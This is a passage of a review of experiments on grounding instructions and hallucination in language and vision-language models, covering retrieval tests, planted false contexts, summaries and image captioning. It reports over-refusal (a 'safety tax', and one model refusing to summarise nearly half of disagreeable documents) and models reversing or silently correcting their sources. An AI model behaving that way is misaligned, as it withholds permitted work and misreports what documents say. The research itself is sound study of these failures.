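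Under the strict prompt, the models also had to list the facts they had used, and Canedo checked these lists against the source. When the facts were written as plain sentences, about 10% of the listed facts did not match any fact in the prompt. Some of these mismatches may be scoring errors. When the facts were written in Cypher, a computer notation, the scoring program had marked many correct citations as wrong, and fixing this raised the share of matching facts from 69% to 84%. But scoring errors are unlikely to explain every mismatch, so the models probably still invented some evidence despite the instruction to use only the provided facts.

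### A finding that Canedo withdrew

Canedo first compared models that received both the correct facts and the strict prompt with models that received neither. The facts helped on simple questions, but they seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 on questions that depend on a chain of three facts and by 0.338 on chains of four. The obvious interpretation was that lists of facts interfere with complicated reasoning.

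The apparent harm from supplying facts came from the instruction given with them. In the earlier comparison, one group of models had facts and a ban on outside knowledge, and the other had neither. When Canedo gave both groups the strict prompt containing the ban, the facts raised F1 by 0.268 for chains of three and by 0.147 for chains of four, although the second estimate rests on 12 questions and is not statistically significant.

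For the question "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the software that collected the facts picked the wrong people, so the list described Alexander von Humboldt, Alex Salmond and the racing driver Jenson Button. A model that follows the strict prompt cannot answer from this list, even if it could answer correctly without the list. Such gaps were common among the harder questions. Of the 11 four-fact questions whose answers could have appeared in the list, only 4 had complete answers there.

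So with a grounding instruction, a model's answers leave out information that the source lacks. A bank or hospital may want that, but someone who only wants to know where a poet is buried probably doesn't.

The withdrawal is limited. When the models with facts got the permissive prompt instead, the facts still appeared to lower F1 for chains of four, from 0.545 to 0.425. That comparison again used two different prompts and the same 12 questions, and Canedo considers the question open.

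A researcher who removes the documents from a prompt can easily make this mistake by also removing the instruction to use only those documents, since it no longer seems to apply. Canedo suspects that other retrieval evaluations have the same flaw, but did not survey them. When a study reports that retrieval made a model worse, it is worth checking whether the two prompts matched.

### Questions a model can answer from memory

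All of Canedo's questions are about entities in Wikidata, which very probably appeared in the models' training data. When a model answers correctly with a source supplied, the answer may therefore have come from either the source or the training data.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured how serious this is for three widely used question-answering tests, HotpotQA, WikiHop and QASC. They asked three models the questions without any documents. Then they rewrote the questions and documents using SeedRG, a method that replaces each name with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as one composer's name with another's. The method keeps the relations between the names, so the new question should require the same reasoning. They then asked a model each new question three times without the document, and discarded the question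 if any reply contained the right answer.

In one example, the original question is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band. A model correctly answers "Italian-Scottish" without seeing a document. In the rewritten version, the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony and the correct answer is "Galician-Welsh", but the model replies "Unknown".

The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly without a document, before and after the names changed.

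| Model | HotpotQA | WikiHop | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% → 1% | 63% → 11% | 75% → 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% → 14% | 39% → 13% | 82% → 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% → 4% | 40% → 6% | 77% → 16% |

QASC is a multiple-choice test, so lucky guesses probably account for some of what remains. Each test had only 70 to 100 questions, but the drop is large in every cell.

Accuracy with the right documents also fell. On HotpotQA, GPT-5 answered 84% of the original questions correctly when it had the supporting documents, but only 43% of the rewritten ones. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, a good part of the original score came from memory. The rewriting may instead have made some questions confusing. Liu and colleagues checked that the structure had survived, but they used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to do the rewriting, and it is hard to change every name in several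 linked documents without a mistake.

Liu and colleagues compared retrieval systems and did not test a grounding instruction, but their results explain why ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to evaluate one. Suppose a model is asked which country the Lyon office is in, and its only source is a memo that doesn't say. Without the instruction, the model answers "France" and gets a point. With it, the model declines and gets none, although it has done what the prompt required, so the instruction looks harmful. If the memo does name the country, the model answers correctly with or without the instruction. The instruction then looks pointless, because the score doesn't show whether the model used the memo.

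Invented names solve this problem, but a model knows nothing about Mellow Vibes Harmony, so it has no true facts about the band to add. A test with such names can detect inventions like Paul Meyer, but it will produce few additions like the remark about south-eastern France. To study those additions, a researcher would need to use real documents, compare a neutral prompt with a strict one, and check every claim in the answers against the source, which F1 on short answers does not do.

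### Invented facts in a long novel

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted new facts about the characters in Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories that runs to about two million tokens. Because these facts were new, a model's memory was of little use in the test. They then asked each model 30 questions. Some asked for a fact stated outright in the text, others for a conclusion that follows from the planted facts, and others for information that the text does not contain.

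The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose fast, inexpensive models because companies use these for large volumes of routine work. They condensed the novels to ten different lengths, up to the longest text each model accepts, and placed the paragraph of new facts at ten different depths. They therefore gave each model 100 quizzes with each of two prompts.

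Both prompts told the model to look for the information in the story and, if the story did not state it, to give the most logical answer it could infer "without adding new assumptions". The second prompt added a rule that if the story neither stated nor implied the information, the model must answer "Not mentioned in the text or story." The rule also prohibited assumptions, inference beyond the text and hallucination, and ended with "Don't make it up."

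The first prompt, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call standard, is not neutral in the sense used here, because it already discourages additions. It also asks for an answer to every question and offers no way to decline, even when the story does not contain the answer. The extra rule both lets the model decline and prohibits additions more strongly, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

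GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, against a key. A human independently graded 60 of the responses and agreed with it on 59. The table below gives the average scores under the standard prompt and with the extra rule. "Faithfulness" here is the share of questions without an answer in the text for which the model did not make one up.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
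|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

The rule reduced GPT-5 mini's made-up answers from 25.9% to 10.2% of the questions that had no answer in the text. But the model also missed about 6% more of the facts that were there. With the longest texts, of 272,000 tokens, its score for stated facts fell from 89% to 72%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this lost accuracy a "safety tax" and attribute it to over-refusal, in which the model declines to answer although the source contains the answer.

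The results for Gemini and Claude barely changed. Gemini still made up answers to 13% of the unanswerable questions, even though the prompt told it not to invent anything and gave it a sentence to use for declining. Perhaps a further instruction makes little difference to these two models once they have the standard prompt. A comparison with a truly neutral prompt might have shown a larger effect.

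DeepSeek had the best trade-off, with faithfulness up 4.5 points and stated facts down 0.7 points. The same instruction can evidently help one model, make no difference to a second and cause a larger loss of stated facts in a third, so developers can't assume that a result for one model holds for another. Neither this experiment nor Canedo's includes GPT-6.2 or its contemporaries.

On average, the extra rule changed three models' inference scores by half a point or less, and GPT-5 mini lost less on inferences than on stated facts. Google Cloud's warning about "do not infer" might suggest that questions requiring inference would suffer most. One possible reason they did not is that the rule bans only inference "beyond the text", while the prompt still asks for conclusions that clearly follow from it. With the longest texts, however, GPT-5 mini lost slightly more on inferences (20 points) than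 on stated facts (17 points).

### When refusal looks like faithfulness

A model can look faithful by refusing to answer, as on Vectara's leaderboard. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that answered "Not mentioned" to every question would score 100% for faithfulness, and some of their results come close to this.

A further set of quizzes used the longest text that each model accepts, with ten planted facts scattered through it in nine different patterns. In the pattern with most of the facts near the middle, GPT-5 mini got 60% of the stated facts and 60% of the inferences right under the standard prompt, and scored 80% for faithfulness. With the extra rule, it got 0% of both right but scored 100% for faithfulness.

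However, each pattern was tested with only one quiz per prompt, and the model writes all 30 answers in one reply. One bad reply can ruin a whole quiz, so the individual zeros are weak evidence. In another pattern with facts clustered near the middle, GPT-5 mini got none of the stated facts right under the standard prompt, so the extra rule cannot have caused every such failure.

Averages over the nine patterns are somewhat more informative. GPT-5 mini's score for stated facts fell from 72% to 49%, while its faithfulness rose from 70% to 91%. DeepSeek's score for stated facts fell from 98% to 89%, although it had lost almost nothing when the facts were together in one paragraph. Claude's faithfulness rose from 83% to 93%, mostly because of one pattern in which it rose from 30% to 90%. Gemini's score for stated facts was 81% with both prompts.

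Whether the extra rule is worth having depends on how often people ask questions that the source cannot answer. Let p be the share of such questions, and suppose that a made-up answer is exactly as bad as a needless refusal. For GPT-5 mini, averaged over all text lengths, the rule prevents 15.7 made-up answers per hundred unanswerable questions and loses 6.1 correct answers per hundred questions about stated facts. It improves the total if

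> 15.7 × p > 6.1 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above 28%. With the longest texts, the gain and the loss are both 17 points, so more than half of the questions would have to be unanswerable.

In most uses a made-up answer is worse than a refusal, because the reader may act on it. If a made-up answer is five times as bad as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 7% on average and 17% for the longest texts. A developer who searches a large archive, where many questions will have no answer, should probably include the rule. Someone who has already chosen the right document may lose more from the rule than they gain, at least with this model.

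Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested only the strict wording. They expect that a softer instruction, one that calls for accuracy without requiring refusal, would recover some of the lost answers but also lead to more invented ones.

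## Experiments in which the document conflicts with what the model believes

Tests with invented names cannot catch a model recalling facts. For that, researchers plant a false statement about something the model knows well. Suppose the memo read "Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office, in northern Italy, from March", and a model had to name the country. The answer "Italy" would come from the memo, and "France" from parametric knowledge. (A model "believes" something, in this sense, if it gives that answer without a document.)

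The answer "France" is true but contradicts the false memo, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. Most experiments of this kind therefore measure contradictions. Additions appear only when the document doesn't answer the question or when the model adds its own comment.

Early work, including Zhou and colleagues' *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), altered a few words in a document. That paper looked for prompts that keep a model to its source. *ClashEval* (2024) changed the answers in reference texts by varying amounts, from subtle to blatant, and found that a false document can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right.

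*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 chat models on 4,900 questions, about 1,000 of which came with a false passage on school science. In one example, the passage claims that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a tree branch floats. The answer scored as correct is "Wood is magnetic", not "Wood is buoyant". Even the best models of 2024 often failed to follow the passages, and larger models did not reliably do better. But every prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so the results show how well models follow that instruction, not what they do without it.

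### A true statement about the wrong year

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral prompt. It contained a multiple-choice question with five options, one or two short statements, and an instruction to answer with a single letter, but no hint about how to use the statements. One option was always "Insufficient information".

There are 959 questions, each with three kinds of statement, or "context". For the question of who was prime minister of India on 10 February 2012, they are:

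- **Gold context:** Manmohan Singh was prime minister on that date. This is true and answers the question.
- **Out-of-scope context:** Atal Bihari Vajpayee was prime minister in 2002. This is true but concerns another year.
- **False context:** Atal Bihari Vajpayee was prime minister on 10 February 2012.

The out-of-scope and false contexts both suggest the same wrong answer, Vajpayee. For a question about a film award, they both suggest *Green Book*, which is wrong because it belongs to a different year.

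The six models were open-weight and fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first asked every question without any context and kept only those each model answered correctly, which left 388 to 512 questions per model. On average, the models switched to the planted wrong answer in 75.4% of cases with the false context and 29.3% with the out-of-scope context. Without OLMo 2 13B, which switched in 72.8% of cases with the out-of-scope context, the second average falls to 20.6%.

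Some of the answers that the models supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses. In a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues rearranged the options twice, and only 62% of the initially correct answers stayed correct in all three arrangements. On the questions that the models answered correctly every time, the false context still misled them much more often (57.9%) than the out-of-scope context did (17.6%), but the headline figures are somewhat too high because they include the guesses.

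The out-of-scope context is more useful for studying additions. A statement about 2002 doesn't reveal who led India in 2012, so a model that stays within its source has to choose "Insufficient information". The models did this only 12.2% of the time. In 56.8% of cases they gave the right answer, which they could only have got from memory or by guessing. This is direct evidence that models add outside facts under a neutral prompt, although the conditions encouraged it, because the researchers had selected questions the models could answer unaided and included the right answer among the options.

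The models often failed to notice that a statement was about something else. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether the out-of-scope context applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch in 62.4% of cases. Even when a model recognised the mismatch, the same statement led it to the wrong answer about 20% of the time. Out-of-scope context misled the models most often, in 73.6% of cases, when it concerned something with the same name as the subject of the question, such as the Adams Townships in Ohio's Clinton and Coshocton counties.

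### The same questions with a strict prompt

Canedo's experiments compared a prompt that forbids outside knowledge with prompts that invite it, but included no neutral prompt. Wang and colleagues ran their test with a neutral prompt and again with a strict, "context-faithful" one. The strict prompt told the models to use only evidence about the exact person, time and conditions in the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence was missing or contradictory. The table gives the average results with the neutral prompt and then with the strict one. The remaining answers were other wrong options.

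| Context supplied | Right answer | Planted wrong answer | "Insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Out-of-scope | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| False | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Gold and out-of-scope | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| Gold and false | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

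The second row has the clearest result. With the strict prompt, right answers from memory fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, and the models usually reported that the information was insufficient. Most of the remaining errors in that row come from OLMo 2, which still chose the planted answer 62.6% of the time, compared with an average of 5.5% for the other five models.

The instruction lowered accuracy even when the source was right. With the gold context alone, correct answers fell from 98.68% to 91.26%. Of the 7.4 points lost, 6.8 went to wrong options and only 0.6 to "Insufficient information", so over-refusal, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili gave as the explanation for GPT-5 mini's lost answers, accounts for very little of the drop here. Under the strict prompt, Qwen3 8B answered 77.9% correctly and Qwen3 14B 81.3%, while the other four models scored between 93.0% and 99.4%. The models had to reply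 with one letter and no reasoning, so a long instruction may have confused the weaker ones. The prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

The bottom row gives the results when a search returns one true and one false statement. With the neutral prompt, the models chose the false answer in 3.9% of cases when the true statement came first and in 38.1% when the false one did. Both statements followed the question, so the first was also nearer to it, and either the order or the nearness could explain the difference. The strict prompt asked the models to abstain when two statements conflicted. Gemma 3 12B abstained 99% of the time, but Qwen3 32B did so only 7% of the time.

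### Summaries of documents that the model disagrees with

Answering a multiple-choice question is very different from writing a summary. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built FaithConflict, a collection of 940 pairs of documents. Each document is a report of a large research study, about 264 words long. The two reports in a pair are identical except that one supports a claim that models accept and the other supports its opposite. For example, one report supports putting infants to sleep on their backs, and the other supports putting them to sleep on their stomachs. The pairs cover health, science, social prejudice, facts, mathematics, and open questions such as whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness.

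The basic prompt was neutral: "Below is a document. Summarize it in one sentence." A language model then judged whether each summary reported the claim as the document stated it. On a sample of 100 summaries, its verdicts always matched the majority of five human annotators. The main measure is

> gap = % of faithful summaries for agreeable documents − % for disagreeable documents

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the 22 model versions tested, at 32.3 points (99.0 − 66.7). The smallest gap was 3.8 points. On the open questions, where models have no firm belief, the average gap was about zero.

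This gap combines several responses to a claim that conflicts with what the model believes, so it doesn't measure how often models add information. A model can reverse the claim, for instance by reporting that a study found "no evidence" for something the study had supposedly confirmed, which is an intrinsic hallucination. It can also refuse to write the summary or weaken "confirmed" to "claims", neither of which adds a fact. Only labels such as "falsely" and appended corrections ("However, the correct value is 0.14") add outside information, and even these don't fit the definition of extrinsic hallucination perfectly, since they disagree with the source as well as going beyond it.

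Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the disagreeable documents on health, science and prejudice. When the false claim was about an ordinary fact or mathematics, it didn't refuse, but it added a correction to the end of 23.4% of its summaries.

Zahraei and colleagues then added a grounding instruction to the same prompt, telling the model to report only what the document states and not to add its "own knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about the claim. This allowed a comparison that RAGTruth could not offer, between the same model's summaries of the same document with and without the instruction. The table shows the results for three models on the disagreeable documents. The OLMo and Tulu models are the versions from just after preference training, a stage described below.

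| Model | Label or correction added | Claim weakened | Claim reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% → 0.6% | 7.3% → 2.3% | 8.7% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 6.1% → 1.6% | 9.3% → 7.4% | 11.3% → 2.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 12.9% → 5.5% | 4.5% → 12.4% | 14.6% → 5.7% |

The instruction removed most of the labels and corrections from GPT-4o's and OLMo's output and more than half from Tulu's. It was at least as effective at reducing reversals. Tulu weakened claims more often when given the instruction, so it may have replaced some reversals, labels and corrections with phrases like "the study claims".

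Across the 15 models that received the instruction, the median improvement in faithfulness was 8.8 points, but only five models ended above 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's faithfulness rose from 66.7% to 75.5%. Four models became less faithful and one did not change. Gemma 3 12B had the largest drop, from 86.7% to 80.1%. Under the neutral prompt, it had often reported a prejudiced claim accurately and added a separate note that the claim was wrong. Zahraei and colleagues count such a summary as faithful because the reader can tell the claim from the comment. When the instruction banned comments, the model stopped adding these notes, but it often misrepresented the document instead of reporting it plainly.

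The scoring treated "according to the document" as weakening the claim, although a careful writer might well use that phrase. The judge also looked for corrections and judgements, not harmless background, so it would probably have passed a remark like the one about south-eastern France as faithful. The near-perfect scores for documents that match what the model believes therefore don't prove that models add nothing to them.

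The documents are artificial too. Zahraei and colleagues also tested 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Under the neutral prompt, seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37% to 46% of the posts. Reversals almost disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses, and most of the unfaithful summaries weakened the claim. But "the author claims" seems a good way to report an anonymous post, so this rate probably overstates the problem.

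### How the gap changes during training

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. A last stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. The intermediate versions of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are public, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure the gap, in points, after each stage.

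| Model | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled the gap in every case, and the last stage did little to close it. During preference training of Tulu 3 70B, labels and corrections together rose from 0.8% to 6.9% of summaries, while reversals rose from 2.8% to 23.9%.

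Safety training could cause this behaviour, since it teaches models not to spread dangerous or prejudiced claims. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without the safety examples. After preference training, removing these examples reduced the gap on health, science and prejudice from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but increased the gap on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. The safety examples explain part of the behaviour, but most of it remained without them.

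Another clue comes from the Tulu 3 reward model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. It usually gave the faithful answer the higher score. For documents with false facts, however, the faithful answer won only 23% of 104 pairs. Training on such preferences could well teach a model to correct its source. (Preference training can also reduce the gap, if its pairs favour faithful summaries.)

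### Does the wording of the instruction matter?

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared ten wordings of a grounding instruction as a baseline for its own method. Its passages contain false statements, for example that the BBC developed macOS. With no instruction, these passages changed the answers of three small models in 42% to 54% of cases.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 46%, whereas the same model accepted the false context 78% of the time in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to format, since one test required a letter and the other a written answer. Plausibility may also contribute, because a minimum wage from the wrong year is much easier to believe than a BBC operating system.

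Ho and colleagues tested the instruction wordings only on passages that a model had resisted, so the success rate without an instruction is zero by definition in this part of the study. A model succeeds if it gives the passage's answer without taking it back. The table shows the range of success rates from the worst wording to the best.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
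| Written to support the false fact | 55–96% | 40–69% | 66–99% |
| Web text with one name changed | 16–74% | 13–39% | 17–54% |

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal, but no wording was best for every model. "Answer the question based on the context", probably the most natural choice, came fifth of ten for Llama and last for Gemma. Ho and colleagues picked the best wording after seeing the scores, and a developer would have to run a similar test to do the same. Instructions helped much less on the web text, perhaps because only the first mention of a name had changed and the rest of the passage still described the real person or thing.

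One passage places Paris in Asia. With Mistral, seven of the ten instruction wordings failed on this passage, including "Assume everything in the context is true and answer accordingly." The three that worked told the model to follow the context "even if it is false or contradicts known facts", to ignore its prior knowledge, or to treat the passage as fiction. This is only one example, but all three indicate that the passage may differ from reality.

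The length of the answer also affected the results. All ten wordings ended with a request for a one-word answer. For Gemma, the best wording succeeded 99% of the time with this request and 81% without it, because without it the model sometimes stated the false fact and then added that it was incorrect. Studies that test a grounding instruction only on one-word answers may therefore overstate how well it works for longer ones.

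The effect of an instruction can also fade during a conversation. Ho and colleagues asked the same question again later in the conversation, without repeating the passage or the instruction. Llama kept 81% of its answers that had first followed the passage, Mistral kept 78% and Gemma kept 52%.

Asking a model to reason before it writes can affect faithfulness even more than the wording of a ban does. When Zahraei and colleagues told models summarizing study reports to "think step by step about what the document claims", Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for disagreeable documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% for agreeable ones. Its reasoning often assessed whether the document was credible. But the same request made all seven models more faithful on the Reddit posts, so it is hard to give general advice about it.

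### When the document is wrong

A grounding instruction is based on the assumption that the answer should match the source. If the source is false, a faithful answer is false too. In the prime minister example, a model that always follows the false context will always name Vajpayee, which is wrong. Wang and colleagues count that answer as a failure because their questions are about the world, whereas Ming and colleagues count "wood is magnetic" as a success because their prompt makes the passage the only authority. A model that always follows the context could therefore rank first on one test and last on the other.

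Zahraei and colleagues propose a reasonable way to divide the cases, based on what the user asks. If someone asks what a document claims, the answer should report the claim, true or not. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, the model should give good advice whatever a document says. A doctor summarising a patient's account, or a lawyer summarising the other side's argument, needs the errors left in, because a silent correction would hide what they have to deal with.

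Many requests fall between these cases. A parent who asks for a summary of a leaflet on infant sleep probably wants to know how to put a baby to bed. If the leaflet recommends laying babies on their stomachs, a faithful summary passes on dangerous advice. A summary that says to lay them on their backs instead is safer, but it hides the leaflet's error, so the parent may go on trusting the leaflet.

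The case for letting models correct their sources also depends on how often the models are right. When a document and a model disagree, at most one is correct. If the document is right in a share q of these disagreements, following the model's memory gives a correct answer in at most 1 − q of them. In the conflicts Ho and colleagues set up, the document was always false and the model's belief always true, so q was zero. They acknowledge that they did not test a correct document against an outdated belief.

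When an office memo announces a new appointment, q must be close to one, because the memo is newer than the model's training. If the model remembers an earlier head of the Lyon office and "corrects" the memo, it would replace a true fact with an outdated one. Similarly, Mistral rejected a passage about "Windows 13", saying no such product existed. Any model would conclude the same about a real product released after its training ended.

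Following the source is usually the better default for private, recent or specialised documents, where the model knows least, but it isn't always right. For public documents about safety, the best answer is probably the kind that Gemma gave before the instruction stopped it, an accurate report followed by a clearly separate note. A strict grounding instruction forbids the note because it is outside information. A developer could allow it by asking the model to summarise only what the document states and to put any doubts about its accuracy under a separate heading. Neither Zahraei and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues tested such an instruction.

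## Experiments with images and video

Suppose someone attaches a photo of the Lyon office to the memo and asks a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to describe the photo. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual design of such models. An encoder divides the photo into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second component converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the photo as extra tokens alongside the user's text and writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

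The model receives a video as a set of still frames. The video tests described below supply at most 50 frames per video, so anything that happens between two frames is missing from the source.

The language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text before it is trained on any images, so it strongly favors words that often appear together. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call these tendencies language priors in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*. Their example is a model that mentions a computer when describing a picture of an office without one. When they gave LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, two completely different images with the same opening words of a caption, it continued both captions in much the same way.

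### Counting invented objects

Researchers usually score captions with CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

> CHAIRi = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
>
> CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

Suppose the office photo shows a chair, a potted plant, a cup, a clock and a book, and a model writes "A laptop and a cup stand next to a potted plant, with a chair in front." One of the four objects in the caption, the laptop, is not in the photo, so CHAIRi is 1/4, or 25%. If the model writes nine other captions with no invented objects, its CHAIRs is 1/10, or 10%. A model can score well here too by writing very little, so most studies also report coverage, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions, which is 3/5 in this example.

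CHAIR was designed for COCO, a collection of photos whose labels cover 80 kinds of object. It measures only whether a caption mentions objects of these kinds that are not in the photo. A caption can therefore score well and still contain wrong colours, numbers or positions, or outside facts such as Lyon being in south-eastern France.

Asking for more detail can make a model more likely to describe objects that aren't in the image. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, tested an older model, InstructBLIP, on COCO photos. When the prompt asked for a short caption, 3.1% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 60.9% when it asked for a detailed description. The share of mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 2.4% to 27.0%, so the increase wasn't only because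 longer captions mention more objects. For a second model, mPLUG-Owl, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 60.6% for short captions to 71.4% for detailed ones.

The short and long outputs were based on the same pictures, whereas in RAGTruth they were based on different articles. The request for detail was therefore enough to cause the extra errors.

### Prompts that ask only for what is visible

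Two studies compared neutral prompts, such as "Describe this image in detail", with versions that added a grounding instruction. Most of the experiments with text did not include this comparison.

In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) asked the model for an accurate description that concentrated on "verifiable visual elements such as colors, textures, shapes, and compositions", and told it to avoid assumptions, inferences and information not in the image. Nguyen and colleagues wrote eleven instructions and put a random one before each request. One was "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image", and another told the model to describe only what is clearly visible.

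The table gives the results on COCO photos without and with the added instruction. The first two rows come from Mañas and colleagues and the third from Nguyen and colleagues.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.9% → 44.0% | 15.1% → 13.5% | 81.3% → 80.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20.5% → 25.2% | 5.8% → 6.1% | 71.5% → 71.9% |
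| InstructBLIP | 59.1% → 45.1% | 25.8% → 20.9% | 71.3% → 63.1% |

The instruction helped LLaVA-1.5 slightly but seems to have made Llama 3.2 Vision worse, probably because it made Llama's captions longer. They grew from 92 to 160 on the study's length measure, perhaps because the instruction listed colours, textures and shapes to describe, while the length of LLaVA's captions hardly changed. The share of objects in Llama's captions that were invented stayed about the same, but the share of captions with at least one invented object rose, as longer captions have more chances to include one. On a second set of images, the share of objects that were invented fell from 6.1% to 5.5%, while the share of captions with an invented object rose again.

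InstructBLIP improved the most, but it also left out more of what was in the pictures. This is not surprising, because one of the eleven instructions told it to keep to the central objects and avoid unnecessary details. Nguyen and colleagues report only the average over all eleven instructions, so their results don't isolate the effect of asking for "only what is clearly visible."

A developer using such an instruction should probably add a length limit and leave out any list of things to describe. All three models are small and old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

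### Changing how the model writes a caption

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a decoding method uses the scores to choose one. Contrastive decoding, which researchers also apply to text alone, compares two sets of scores. Zhao and colleagues compute one set with the real image and another with an unrelated image:

> new score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the other image

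The number α controls how strongly the second image counts. Suppose the caption of the office photo has reached "On the desk is a", and the desk has a lamp on it but no laptop. With made-up numbers, "laptop" might score 3.0 with both the office photo and a photo of a beach, because the preceding words alone suggest it. "Lamp" might score 2.5 with the office photo and 0.5 with the beach. Ordinary decoding favours "laptop". If α is 1, "laptop" gets 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 and "lamp" gets 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the method favours "lamp", the word whose score depends on the picture.

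A caption needs some expectations from text to be grammatical. When both images lead to nearly identical scores for all tokens, Zhao and colleagues assume that grammar determines the next word and leave the scores unchanged.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.6% → 43.8% | 72.6% → 75.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 62.6% → 49.8% | 66.9% → 70.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41.8% → 37.6% | 60.2% → 62.7% |
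| Qwen2-VL | 53.8% → 50.6% | 69.4% → 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.2% → 39.4% | 65.7% → 68.1% |

Unlike the prompts, this method reduced inventions without losing coverage. It takes about 10% more time and 5% more memory, and a randomly chosen second image works about as well as a carefully selected one. But the benefit is much smaller for the newer models, and under two points for Qwen2.5-VL. The baseline in these tests also picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, and always taking the top-scoring token might bring part of the same gain. LLaVA-1.5 did this in the experiments by Mañas and colleagues, and 48.9% of its captions contained an invented object, though the two studies used different samples of photos.

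Mañas and colleagues' own method is slower and more effective. The model writes 30 versions of the next sentence, and two small scoring systems rate each one. The first estimates how free the sentence is of invented objects, and the second how many of the picture's objects the caption covers. The program adds the two scores, using weights the user chooses, then keeps the version with the best total and goes on to the next sentence. With all the weight on avoiding inventions, LLaVA-1.5's share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.9% to 18.2%, and its coverage fell from 81.3% to 76.0%. With all the weight on coverage, the share of captions with an invented object rose to 73.4%. The average time per caption rose from 1.4 to 14.8 seconds.

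Llama 3.2 Vision had less room to improve, going from 20.5% to 15.5%. It still improved, though, whereas it had got worse when Mañas and colleagues only asked it to be careful.

Nguyen and colleagues instead trained InstructBLIP, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting only a short learned prefix that goes before every request. When the reward depended only on invented objects, the model learned to mention very little, and coverage fell from 71.3% to 20.6%. They then used a reward that combines precision and coverage as the F1 score does. With this reward, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while coverage fell only to 70.2%. The captions also became about a quarter shorter. The training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, which makes the result look better, but the rate still fell from 72% to 43% on a different collection of photos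 with a broader scoring method.

### Questions about images that nobody supplied

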